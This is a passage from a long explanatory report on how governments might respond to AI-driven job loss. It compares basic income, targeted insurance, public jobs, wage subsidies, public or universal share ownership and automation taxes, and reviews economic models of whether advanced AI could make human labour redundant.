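| 35% larger, with all the gains going to capital | 44% | 75 | $1,875 |
| Ten times as large, with very little going to workers | 5% | 950 | $23,750 |

Because the cost of this rule is always the same fraction of non-labour income, a tax on that income could pay for it without a rise in the tax rate. The rule also suits the future that worries Korinek and Juelfs most, in which output soars and machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

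The payment would help much less in a milder future. If the American economy grew by an extra 35% and all the gains went to owners of capital, someone who had lost a $40,000 job would receive $1,875 a year. To reach $12,000 with the same growth, the payment would have to start at $6,400, which would cost about $1.6 trillion a year for 250 million adults and would not be modest. Profits also tend to fall in a recession, so the payment might shrink while firms were laying people off. This would at least keep a recession from triggering an increase meant for a lasting job shortage, but people would need other benefits to get through the recession.

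### Marinescu's two-part safety net

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) addresses this gap by combining insurance with a universal payment. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small cash sum, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could increase it if jobs became scarce across the economy.

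The insurance is for a future in which people lose their jobs but can find others. Marinescu models it on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which worked well for the few who got it. A study of the program's wage insurance, described on Fradkin and Benzell's podcast, found that people returned to work sooner, in jobs that paid no less than the ones they would otherwise have found. The extra taxes they paid eventually covered the subsidy.

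These good results might not hold in a severe job shortage. Marinescu notes that a programme that helps people search for work stops being effective when it helps many people in the same area, because they compete for the same jobs. Marinescu does not think a massive net loss of jobs is the most likely outcome, but includes the Digital Dividend in case it happens. The dividend would matter especially in the United States, where even food stamps generally require adults who are able to work to have a job or look for one.

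The insurance's one serious weakness is that officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI. Marinescu suggests they could check whether the occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently bought AI software, but accepts that they would approve some claims wrongly and reject others wrongly. Martha Gimbel, who would repair unemployment insurance instead, rejects the whole approach in The Argument: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Offering the longer benefits to everyone laid off would remove the need to decide whether AI was the cause, but people with no work history would still depend on the Digital Dividend.

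The dividend would be tiny for a long time. On the podcast, Marinescu describes a sales tax on digital companies, with the money put into an investment fund that pays its returns to the public. Suppose the tax raised $50 billion a year and the fund earned 4%. After one year the fund could pay each American adult $8, and after ten years, $80. Handing out the tax revenue directly would give each adult $200 a year from the start but build up no savings. The tax might also slow the spread of AI a little, which Marinescu counts as a benefit because workers would have more time to find other jobs.

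### Support from economists and a British minister

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement. People who rarely agree about economic policy, such as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, also signed. Within two days the statement had almost 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

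The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

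The 2026 statement does not mention a basic income or any other payment. One signatory, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, wants companies to redirect AI away from replacing workers. If that succeeded, a basic income would be less necessary. Korinek and Juelfs recall that 1,200 economists wrote to Congress in 1968 in favour of something close to a basic income. American unemployment was then below 4%. The 2026 statement is good evidence that many economists think preparation is urgent, but not that they agree on what to prepare.

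John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution doubts that policymakers should be preparing anything yet. He complained that they were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. His objection works better against regulating AI than against setting up a safety net, because a safety net can be ready for whatever happens without changing what companies build. It applies more to Marinescu's digital tax, which is partly meant to slow AI down.

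Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would need to "soft-land those industries that go away", with "some sort of UBI" and a way for people to retrain throughout their lives. He seems to have meant something closer to targeted support than a universal payment, since the aim was to help workers in the industries that AI disrupts. Basic income was not official policy, as The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit* reported.

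Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister in July, according to *Andy Burnham's cabinet* (Mahmood, 2026). By November, the government had backed the plan that Lee criticises, from a review by the former minister Alan Milburn. The plan would give young people an income floor, but with a means test and obligations in return.

### Objections to an early start

Andrey Fradkin told Marinescu that a basic income paid today would be "trivial" per person, and that people could not stop working even on $1,000 a month. Marinescu replied that the Digital Dividend is meant to start small and grow if needed. That is a fair defence of it as preparation, but it also means the payment would do almost nothing for anyone who lost a job in the next few years.

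The money could do more if it went only to people who had lost work. A basic income of $1,000 a year for 250 million adults would cost $250 billion. The same sum would give $25,000 a year to each of the 10 million people out of work in the permanent displacement scenario. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* makes this objection to funds that would pay out all AI revenue in equal shares, which would leave nothing for people AI had already harmed. Advocates of early payments can answer that governments may not always be able to choose between the two, because voters may tolerate a tax that pays everyone but reject one that pays only the unemployed. BIEN expects a programme for the visibly displaced to become narrow, stigmatised and easy to cut.

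Seth Benzell, the podcast's other host, raised a different worry, that politicians might use a modest plan for the future as a pretext for a huge and unaffordable programme today. Marinescu did not rule this out, but said people may have other reasons to want a basic income and voters are entitled to choose one. People who mainly want to prepare for job scarcity should still be careful about whose proposals they support, because those who favour a basic income for the freedom it gives have no reason to keep it small while jobs are plentiful.

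The possibility of repeal is a stronger objection to the argument from bargaining power. Workers who have become too weak to win a basic income may also be too weak to keep one. Passing the law early helps only if abolishing a payment is harder than refusing to create it. It often is, because people resent losing money they are used to, and a payment to everyone has many defenders.

American experience is mixed, however. In the second half of 2021 the government sent monthly payments to the families of about 60 million children, and then Congress let them lapse. Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Some people would therefore rather give citizens shares in AI companies, because they think property is harder to take away than a benefit. A fund worth tens of billions of dollars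 backed Alaska's dividend, and it protected the dividend from abolition but not from the cut.

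## The view that other measures would serve better, even with few jobs

People who expect jobs to become scarce may still think a basic income is the wrong response. Some want to keep people in work, because a monthly payment does not give anyone colleagues or a sense of purpose. Others would give people shares in the machines instead of a basic income. Still others would tax automation so that fewer people lose their jobs.

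### What people lose besides their pay

The best evidence that work matters for more than money probably comes from refugee camps. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive a job with weekly pay, about the same amount of money without a job, or neither. Dynan and colleagues report that the job improved psychological wellbeing more than the cash did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

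Most adults in the camps had no job, so the people who got only cash lived much as their neighbours did. Shame at being different therefore cannot fully explain why the job helped. But the refugees had very little else to do and could not easily leave. Someone with friends, hobbies and a basic income might miss a job much less.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), however, found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. The researchers attribute the difference to society expecting a 50-year-old, but not a pensioner, to have a job. No longer having to apply for jobs may also have helped. A basic income would remove that obligation too, and if most adults lived on one, being without a job might carry little stigma.

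*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income. How well people do without a job depends on whether they chose to stop working, on what else they have to do, and on local customs and the safety net. The role of choice is a difficulty for supporters of a basic income, because the payment lets people leave a job they dislike but does not let them keep a job that has been eliminated.

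Many Americans seem to dislike the idea of life without jobs. In December 2025 Ramamurti published a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and cheaper than humans. 67% thought a world in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose a public job programme, 31% chose a universal monthly payment, 24% were unsure, and 6% wanted no general help from the government.

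An eight-point lead with a quarter of people undecided is weak support for public jobs. The respondents were also judging a world with few jobs by today's customs. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, thinks people may have to relearn the outlook of the English gentleman, who was respected even though he did no paid work.

### Public jobs

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. The United States came close to this in the 1930s, when the Works Progress Administration employed around 3 million people, or 6% of a labour force of about 50 million. The same share of workers lose their jobs in Dynan and colleagues' permanent displacement scenario.

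The jobs would have to be different today, because construction now needs more skilled labour and expensive equipment. Dynan and colleagues suggest caring for children and older people. Some of this work requires little training. Many people who will need care will not be able to afford it, so public workers would not simply take customers from private ones. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to do more of this work in future but think people will still want a human to do much of it.

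Employing 10 million people in public jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $400 billion in wages, plus supervisors and equipment. This is far less than the $3 trillion for a basic income of $12,000 per adult. But anyone in a private job that paid less than $40,000 would have a reason to apply. If 15 million of them switched, the wage bill would reach $1 trillion. Private employers would then have to raise pay, which many supporters would welcome, or buy machines instead.

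A harder problem arises if machines can do the public jobs as well. People would know that their work was not needed, and it is unclear whether it would still give them a sense of purpose. The experiment in Bangladesh does not settle this, because the refugees did not face replacement by machines. For someone who gets nothing from the job except the wage, a job guarantee would be a basic income with compulsory attendance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, Marinescu would put less emphasis on promoting employment and would guarantee people an income instead.

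A government could avoid forcing anyone into pointless work by paying a basic income and offering public jobs for a modest wage on top. Because the wage would be low, most applicants would be people who value the company and structure of a job. The government would have to pay for both programmes, but the basic income would also support people who are too ill to work or already look after a relative full-time.

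### Wage subsidies and shorter weeks

A wage subsidy keeps people in private jobs by making them cheaper to employ. American payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of labour, and Dynan and colleagues consider abolishing them. Suppose a worker costs $23 an hour, of which $3 is payroll tax. Removing the tax would save the job if a machine that could do the same work cost $21 an hour, but not if it cost $10. Abolishing the tax would also remove the main source of money for Social Security and Medicare, including what is collected on millions of jobs under no threat.

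The subsidy could be larger. Dynan and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Matthew Weinzierl for "large negative tax rates", under which the government adds to what people earn. To bring the pay of someone competing with a $3-an-hour machine up to $20, the government would have to add $17 an hour, or $34,000 a year for a full-time job. This is almost three times Yang's $12,000, and the worker would still be doing work a machine could do for $6,000. Wage subsidies are therefore a good way to save jobs only when machines are not much cheaper than people.

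Another approach is to divide the remaining work among more people. If 6% of workers lost their jobs, there would be enough hours for everyone if the normal week fell from 40 hours to 37.6. But the displaced workers would have to be able to do the work that other people gave up. If hourly pay stayed the same, everyone who had kept a job would earn 6% less. If employers raised hourly pay to make up the difference, labour would cost more, and they would have more reason to use machines instead.

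Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, employers reduce hours instead of dismissing people, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, the scheme helped Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But hours returned to normal when the crisis passed. In a lasting job shortage, the state would have to top up people's pay for the rest of their careers.

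Earlier retirement also frees jobs for other workers, and the German evidence suggests that older people without jobs would welcome it. One purpose of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older people to leave the labour force. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government might lower the age for a full pension, which has risen from 65 to 67, and the age for Medicare. A country that kept lowering its pension age as jobs disappeared would gradually create something like a basic income.

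### Owning the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) ask who controls the capital that produces a government's revenue, and set aside how much revenue it raises. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. They order the main proposals from least to most public control.

| Scheme | Who controls the capital | What citizens get |
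|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Whatever the owners decide to give |
| Basic income | Private owners, subject to taxes and laws | Cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Dividends or public services |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Dividends, and perhaps votes in the company |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen, who can also shut down a particular machine | The same, plus something like the power to strike |

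Trammell and Ho use the idea of giving every citizen a switch for part of the power grid to show what control over capital would mean at the extreme. Nobody is seriously planning to hand out such switches. Once robots did all the work, switching off a machine would take the place of a strike.

Phil Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger case for spreading ownership in December 2025. They predicted that people who lose their economic power to AI will lose political power too, and that "only redistributing capital itself" would keep real power widely spread. On this view, a basic income would not be enough, because it depends on a government that may no longer have reason to care what most people think.

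In a later essay, Trammell and Ho are less certain. They point out that every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour earns little, such as the disabled and especially the elderly. These payments have survived for decades. But pensioners live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and they can vote in countries that still depend on those workers, so their experience may be a poor guide to a country that needs hardly any workers.

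Public ownership has practical advantages over taxes even if democracy is safe. Dynan and colleagues note that a narrow majority can cut a tax, whereas selling a large public stake would probably meet more legal and political resistance. Companies also work hard to reduce their tax bills so they can pay their shareholders more, and the public would be one of those shareholders. The public would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad. Public ownership might matter most in countries with no large AI companies to tax, because their governments could still buy shares in foreign ones.

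In *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith recommends public stakes along with policies to promote human work. He argues that nobody can predict what AI will do to jobs and incomes, so governments should choose measures that are likely to help whatever happens.

### How the public would get its shares

A sovereign wealth fund is usually a government body run by professional investors. Laws set out where its money comes from and when the government may withdraw it, according to a Fortune (2026) article on Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for an AI fund.

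The main difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. To pay $12,000 a year to 250 million adults from a 4% return, it would need $75 trillion, roughly the value of all the companies on American stock exchanges. The government could borrow to buy shares, but it would lose money if they returned less than the interest on its debt. It could instead buy shares with tax revenue, or make companies pay a tax in shares, as some scholars have proposed for firms that develop generative AI. If the tax applied only to AI firms, officials would have to decide which companies qualify.

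If investors already expect AI to make a company very profitable, its share price will reflect that. A fund that paid the market price would then do unusually well only if AI turned out to be more profitable than investors expected. The fund might still be useful as insurance, because profits would probably be highest in a future where machines had replaced most workers. But a fund that bought only public shares could miss much of the gain. According to Trammell and Patel, firms without publicly traded shares held 19% of American corporate capital in 2025, up from 8% in 2000.

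The government could instead give each person an account. The account might hold index fund shares that young adults could sell whenever they liked, or claims on a public fund that they could not sell and that became a pension in old age. People who can sell their shares may soon sell them all. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with the most valuable firms. A ban on sales prevents this, but an owner who can neither sell the shares nor choose the investments has little control over them.

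Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why the state might choose for people, rather than pay a basic income and let them decide whether to buy shares. People may save too little, one person's ownership may protect others by keeping power dispersed, and a large fund can make investments that small savers cannot. The second reason matters most to anyone with Trammell and Patel's fears, because a person who spends the whole payment on rent leaves everyone slightly less protected.

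Still, a share is only a legal claim, and a government willing to abolish a basic income might also be willing to cancel its citizens' shares or empty a public fund. Ownership probably makes such a promise harder to break and the breach more obvious, but it does not give people the independent power that workers have when somebody needs their labour.

### Altman and the move away from cash alone

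Sam Altman once seemed to be one of the best-known supporters of cash payments, and helped pay for a large American trial of them. Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Altman instead favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. People could use their share, sell it or give it away.

Altman no longer thinks a fixed amount of cash could be enough by itself, but this is less of a reversal than it sounds. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* already proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a national fund, which would pay all adults in cash and shares.

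Most people given a share of computing power would presumably sell it to pay for food and housing, so their income from it would depend on its price. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that the value of computation has historically halved every 18 months. An allowance that followed this pattern would lose three-quarters of its value in three years. AI may have broken the pattern, since Patel noted that a leading AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years before. Even so, a wealth fund would spread the risk over many industries, and it would not guarantee a market for the product that Altman's company depends on.

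### Why firms might automate too much

A Brookings report calls measures that slow automation "brakes". They include rules that keep a human involved in a task. The usual argument for brakes is that workers need time to adjust. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different argument, that firms may automate so much that they reduce their own profits.

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the market loses some sales. The firm that dismissed the worker keeps all the saving, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales. Every firm faces the same choice, so they all automate more than they would if they could decide together.

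Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build a model with these symbols:

- N is the number of competing firms.
- w is the yearly wage, c is what AI costs to do the same work, and s = w − c is the saving.
- λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend on what these firms sell.
- η is the fraction of lost wages that dismissed workers get back, through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the sales that all the firms together lose for each worker replaced.

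With their illustrative values and a wage of $50,000, the AI that replaces a worker costs $15,000, so the firm saves $35,000. Workers spend half their income in this market, and dismissed workers get back 30% of their pay, so the sales lost per dismissal, ℓ, are 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000, or $17,500. If there are seven firms, the one that replaces the worker loses $2,500 of those sales, and its six competitors lose $15,000 between them.

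Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and firms start with the easiest. If a firm has already automated a fraction α of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly the work gets harder. The firm stops when this cost and its own lost sales use up the saving:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms decided together, they would take all of ℓ into account and automate a share (s − ℓ)/k of their jobs. With k set at $50,000, seven firms acting separately automate 65% of their jobs, although their profits would be highest at 35%.

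| Share of jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 |
| 35%, if firms decide together | $3,063 | $37,750 |
| 65%, if each decides alone | $813 | $27,250 |

Both owners and workers are worse off when firms automate 65% than when they automate 35%. Persuading the firms of this would not help, because each one does best by automating 65% whatever the others do.

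A firm gains by starting to automate when the number of competitors is above the threshold N* = ℓ/s. If AI cost $45,000, the saving would be only $5,000 and N* would be 3.5. With three firms, each would lose $5,833 in sales for every worker it replaced, which is more than it would save, so none would start. With four, each would lose $4,375, so all of them would start. As AI becomes cheaper, the saving grows and N* falls. If AI cost nothing, N* would be 0.35 in this example, so any market with two or more firms would be over the threshold.

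### What a basic income would change

In the model, a basic income raises every firm's sales because people have more to spend. But a firm gets the same share of that extra spending whether or not it dismisses anyone. Replacing a worker still saves the firm $35,000 and costs it $2,500 in sales, so it still automates 65% of its jobs. The basic income raises people's standard of living but doesn't change how many of them lose their jobs.

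Other popular measures do little better. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of a firm's profit at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. Giving workers half of all profits would reduce automation only from 65% to 64%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the best remedy is to tax a firm for each job it automates, by the amount of sales its competitors lose as a result. In the example, that tax is $15,000 per job, and every firm would stop automating at 35%.

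Payments limited to people who have lost work also help, because they raise η. They make layoffs less harmful but not less common. If they replaced all the lost income, ℓ would be zero. Firms would then automate 70% of their jobs, but this would no longer hurt anyone's sales and would maximize the firms' combined profit.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution against applying their result to every kind of basic income, because they model a payment of a fixed size. A payment that grew as jobs disappeared, like the one Korinek and Juelfs propose, would replace some of the lost spending and weaken the trap in the same way as wage insurance. The model leaves out the taxes needed to fund either policy.

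### How much depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is about where the money goes. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the market. If they spent half, firms would automate 61% of jobs instead of 65%. But the model would still treat the $15,000 that a firm pays for AI, and the cost of installing it, as income for no one. In reality, this money goes to engineers, electricians and shareholders. If they and the owners all spent half their income in this market, as workers do, replacing workers would not reduce sales.

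The trap therefore exists only if the people who gain from automation spend less than the people who lose. They probably do, since rich people save more of their income. Dynan and colleagues warn that total spending could stay too low if capital owners took all the gains. However, savings also add to spending when they pay for things like new data centres. Governments can add to demand as well. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) favours fiscal policy if disruption to jobs causes a shortfall in demand.

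The firms in the basic model produce as much after the layoffs as before, but sell it at lower prices. So while workers' income in the table falls by about 45%, the amount they can buy falls by a smaller percentage.

The result also reverses if dismissed workers find better-paid jobs. Each layoff would then increase other firms' sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, since displaced workers in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses. They suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, but accept that by early 2026 AI had not displaced enough people for this pattern to appear.

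An automation tax would be hard to collect. An old company that replaces 500 clerks has visibly automated 500 jobs, but a new company that never hired clerks has no replaced jobs to tax. If only the old company paid, the tax would mostly help its new competitor. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax. The model gives good reason to doubt that firms will restrain themselves, but it is a much weaker argument that a tax is the only solution.

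### Which measures could replace a basic income, and which could fund one

Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, two economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026). They consider how each would affect people's agency, democratic power and welfare, whether a government could carry it out, and how well it would hold up in different futures. These standards can conflict. Kill switches, for instance, would give citizens a lot of power, but hardly any government could introduce them safely. Better unemployment insurance is easy to introduce but would be of limited use once most people had no work record.

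A Google DeepMind paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated system of several agents to rate 24 measures in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a negative income tax as the foundation, supported by industrial policy. Since a negative income tax can produce the same incomes as a basic income, the disagreement with supporters of a basic income is more about administration than about who should get money.

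The other measures differ in what they would do for a person who has no job, and in whether they would bring in money.

| Measure | What a person without a job gets | Could it fund a basic income? |
|---|---|---|
| Public jobs | A wage, if they are able to work | No |
| Wage subsidies or shorter weeks | Nothing until someone hires them | No |
| Earlier retirement | A pension, if they are old enough | No |
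| Individual share accounts | The returns on their shares | No, because the returns already belong to individuals |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend, if the fund pays one | Yes |
| Automation tax | Nothing directly | Yes, in part |

A wealth fund that pays everyone the same dividend provides a basic income, so it is not really an alternative to one. Amodei's company lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing together as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Public jobs are the clearest substitute for a basic income, at least for people who can work and while there is useful work for them.

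An automation tax would raise too little to pay for much of a basic income in a moderate job shortage. A tax of $15,000 on each of 10 million automated jobs would bring in $150 billion a year. That would pay $15,000 to each of 10 million displaced workers, but only $600 to every adult. Raising the rate would eventually reduce revenue, because firms would automate fewer jobs. By contrast, a wealth fund's dividends would tend to grow as machines replaced more people, but the government would have to buy the shares before it knew whether it would need them.

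## Whether advanced AI would make jobs scarce

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. AI could be different if machines eventually do everything people can do, for less than a person needs to live on.

### Why machines have not ended work so far

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the effect on workers depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to prepare a will and charges $1,000. Software cuts the time to five hours, and competition brings the price down to $500. Lawyers then have half as much of this work if people order the same number of wills, but 50% more if people order three times as many.

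The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson point out that accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping. The remaining work was more specialised, so it paid better but fewer people could do it. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

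Even if people buy hardly any more of a product when its price falls, they have money left for other things. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, gives the example of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. People can only eat so much, so as food got cheaper they spent the extra money on manufactured goods and later on services, and jobs moved to those industries.

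Korinek and Juelfs explain that when machines take people's jobs, those people compete for other jobs, wages fall, and employers find it worthwhile to hire people for work that used to cost too much. People who assume that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes leaves someone permanently unemployed, overlook this fall in wages. Economists call their mistake the lump-of-labour fallacy.

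New kinds of work also appear. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding by Autor and colleagues that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The other 36.5% was about 57 million people, more than the roughly 48 million Americans who had any job in 1940. The older titles as a group therefore did not lose workers, and the new ones account for most of the growth in employment.

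Many forecasts of mass unemployment have failed. American unemployment fell in the years after the Ad Hoc Committee's 1964 warning. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced, but American employment has since grown by about 60%. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do, not how many people would be unemployed. Twelve years later, nearly 20 million more Americans had jobs.

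Some workers did much worse than the average. Korinek and Juelfs cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute most of the fall in less-educated Americans' real wages in recent decades to automation. Korinek and Juelfs also point out that no law of economics requires the pattern of the past 250 years to continue.

### How people could end up like horses

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Owners could have charged less for their horses' work, but they still had to feed them. Once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, lowering the price could not make the horse worth keeping.

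Korinek and Juelfs set out three conditions, each more serious than the one before, that would put human workers in a similar position:

1. Technology reduces the demand for labour, so wages fall even while the economy grows.
2. Machines can replace people in every kind of work.
3. The machines cost less than it takes to keep the workers alive.

Falling wages are worse than a falling labour share, because workers can get a smaller part of a growing economy and still be better off. To define the other two conditions, Korinek and Juelfs write F(ℓ, m) for what the economy produces with ℓ workers and m machines. They measure machines in units that cost $1 each to use. Machines can replace people if, for any number of workers, there is some number of extra machines Δm for which

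F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

Enough extra machines can produce at least as much without any workers. If each worker needs c₀ to survive, labour is redundant when Δm is also less than c₀ℓ.

Wages could fall below the cost of living even if machines could not do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to press the "on" switch each morning. One person is essential but a second adds almost nothing, so if millions competed for the job, it would pay very little.

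This argument does not commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, because new jobs might keep appearing but pay too little to live on.

Korinek and Juelfs also estimate how long it might take for machines to become cheap enough. If their cost halves at a steady rate, then

years = halving time × log₂(starting cost ÷ cost of survival)

In their example, a machine that can replace a worker in the most expensive use costs $1 billion a year, and a person needs $1,000 a year to survive. The machine's cost has to fall by a factor of a million to reach that level, which takes about 20 halvings. If the cost halves every two years, that takes about 40 years. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

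| Starting cost per year | Halves every two years | Halves every year | Halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| $1 million | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| $100,000 | 13 years | 7 years | 3 years |

Starting with a machine a thousand times cheaper would save only as much time as having the cost halve every year instead of every two. Someone who needs $20,000 a year would be in trouble after 31 years, compared with 40 years for someone who needs $1,000 in the original example. Most workers would also face cheap competition before the last ones did, because $1 billion is the cost in the most expensive use.

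However, falling costs can make a machine cheaper than a worker only once the machine can do the work at any price, and costs do not always fall on schedule. Patel noted, for example, that the cost of renting chips had risen.

### Why there could be work but not a living wage

Some people reply that comparative advantage will protect human workers. This is the principle that a rich country gains from trading with a poor one even if the rich country is better at making everything.

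Suppose an AI system can write 20 reports or assess two patients in an hour, while a person can write one report or assess one patient. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to assess a patient, it could write ten reports, while the person could write only one. If computing power is limited, it makes sense for the AI to write reports and the person to see patients.

The most a person can earn depends on what the system costs to run. If it costs $100 an hour, an assessment by the system costs $50, so the person can charge up to $50 for an hour's work. If it costs $4 an hour, the person can charge only $2. The person still has the same comparative advantage and still has work, but cannot live on the pay. In the United States, paying that little would also be illegal in most cases, because the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. Low demand for labour would then lead to unemployment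 instead of very low pay.

Korinek and Juelfs explain that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and describes how to use them best. It does not cover whether the work pays enough to keep them alive.

### Tasks that only people can do

A better reason for optimism is that people may remain essential to a few tasks, and those tasks could become very valuable. Suppose building a house takes 1,000 hours of human work, all of it necessary. If machines take over half the work at almost no cost, the same builders can build twice as many houses. If people want that many, an hour of a builder's time becomes worth twice as many houses. If machines then take over half of the remaining 500 hours, the value of a builder's hour doubles again.

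The tasks that only people can do are a bottleneck, because the economy can grow only as fast as people complete them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which wages keep rising for this reason. In each period, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks, but people are always essential to the rest. In the example of the house, builders earn more and more until machines can do the last hour of work, and then nobody needs a builder to build a house.

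*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

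Comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck for people. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, it would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. That would make it worth spending computing power on, however much it took. Machines therefore end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and people who do the same work earn only the value of the computing power they save:

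wage = computing power needed to do the same work × value of a unit of computing power

In the patient example, an assessment takes the AI system half an hour, so the person earns half of what the system costs per hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise firms would use machines for that work too.

Wages then stop growing with the economy, and the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo's figures give some idea of how long this might take. A human brain may perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. For the labour share to fall to about 1%, computers would need 100 times that capacity. One estimate from 2023 put the capacity of existing computers at about 10²¹, so they would need 20 to 30 doublings from that level, which would take 20 to 30 years at one doubling a year. It could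 happen much sooner if software needs less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

Restrepo is nevertheless more hopeful about wages than Korinek and Juelfs. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because a small group of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people produce today. If their work were worth more there than in the AI economy, production in a competitive market would already be organized that way.

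The weakness of this argument, as Restrepo acknowledges, is that people in such a zone would need other scarce things, such as land and energy, which they might not be able to afford if data centres could pay more. Restrepo answers that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but that would be little help to people who own no land. The argument also covers only total wages, and many individuals could still earn less.

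The effect on workers would depend on what limited automation. If computing power were scarce, firms would automate gradually, workers would have time to move to other tasks, and total wages would keep rising. If computing power were plentiful and automation depended on better software, a single advance could automate the last human task in an occupation and cut its wages at once. People with skills that machines still lacked would earn unusually high wages for a while. Targeted support would therefore suit the early years of such a transition better than a basic income.

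### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may prefer a human even for jobs that machines can do. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work where the human is part of what people pay for, as with teachers, therapists, waiters and craftspeople. AI would make ordinary goods cheaper, leaving people with more money for these services.

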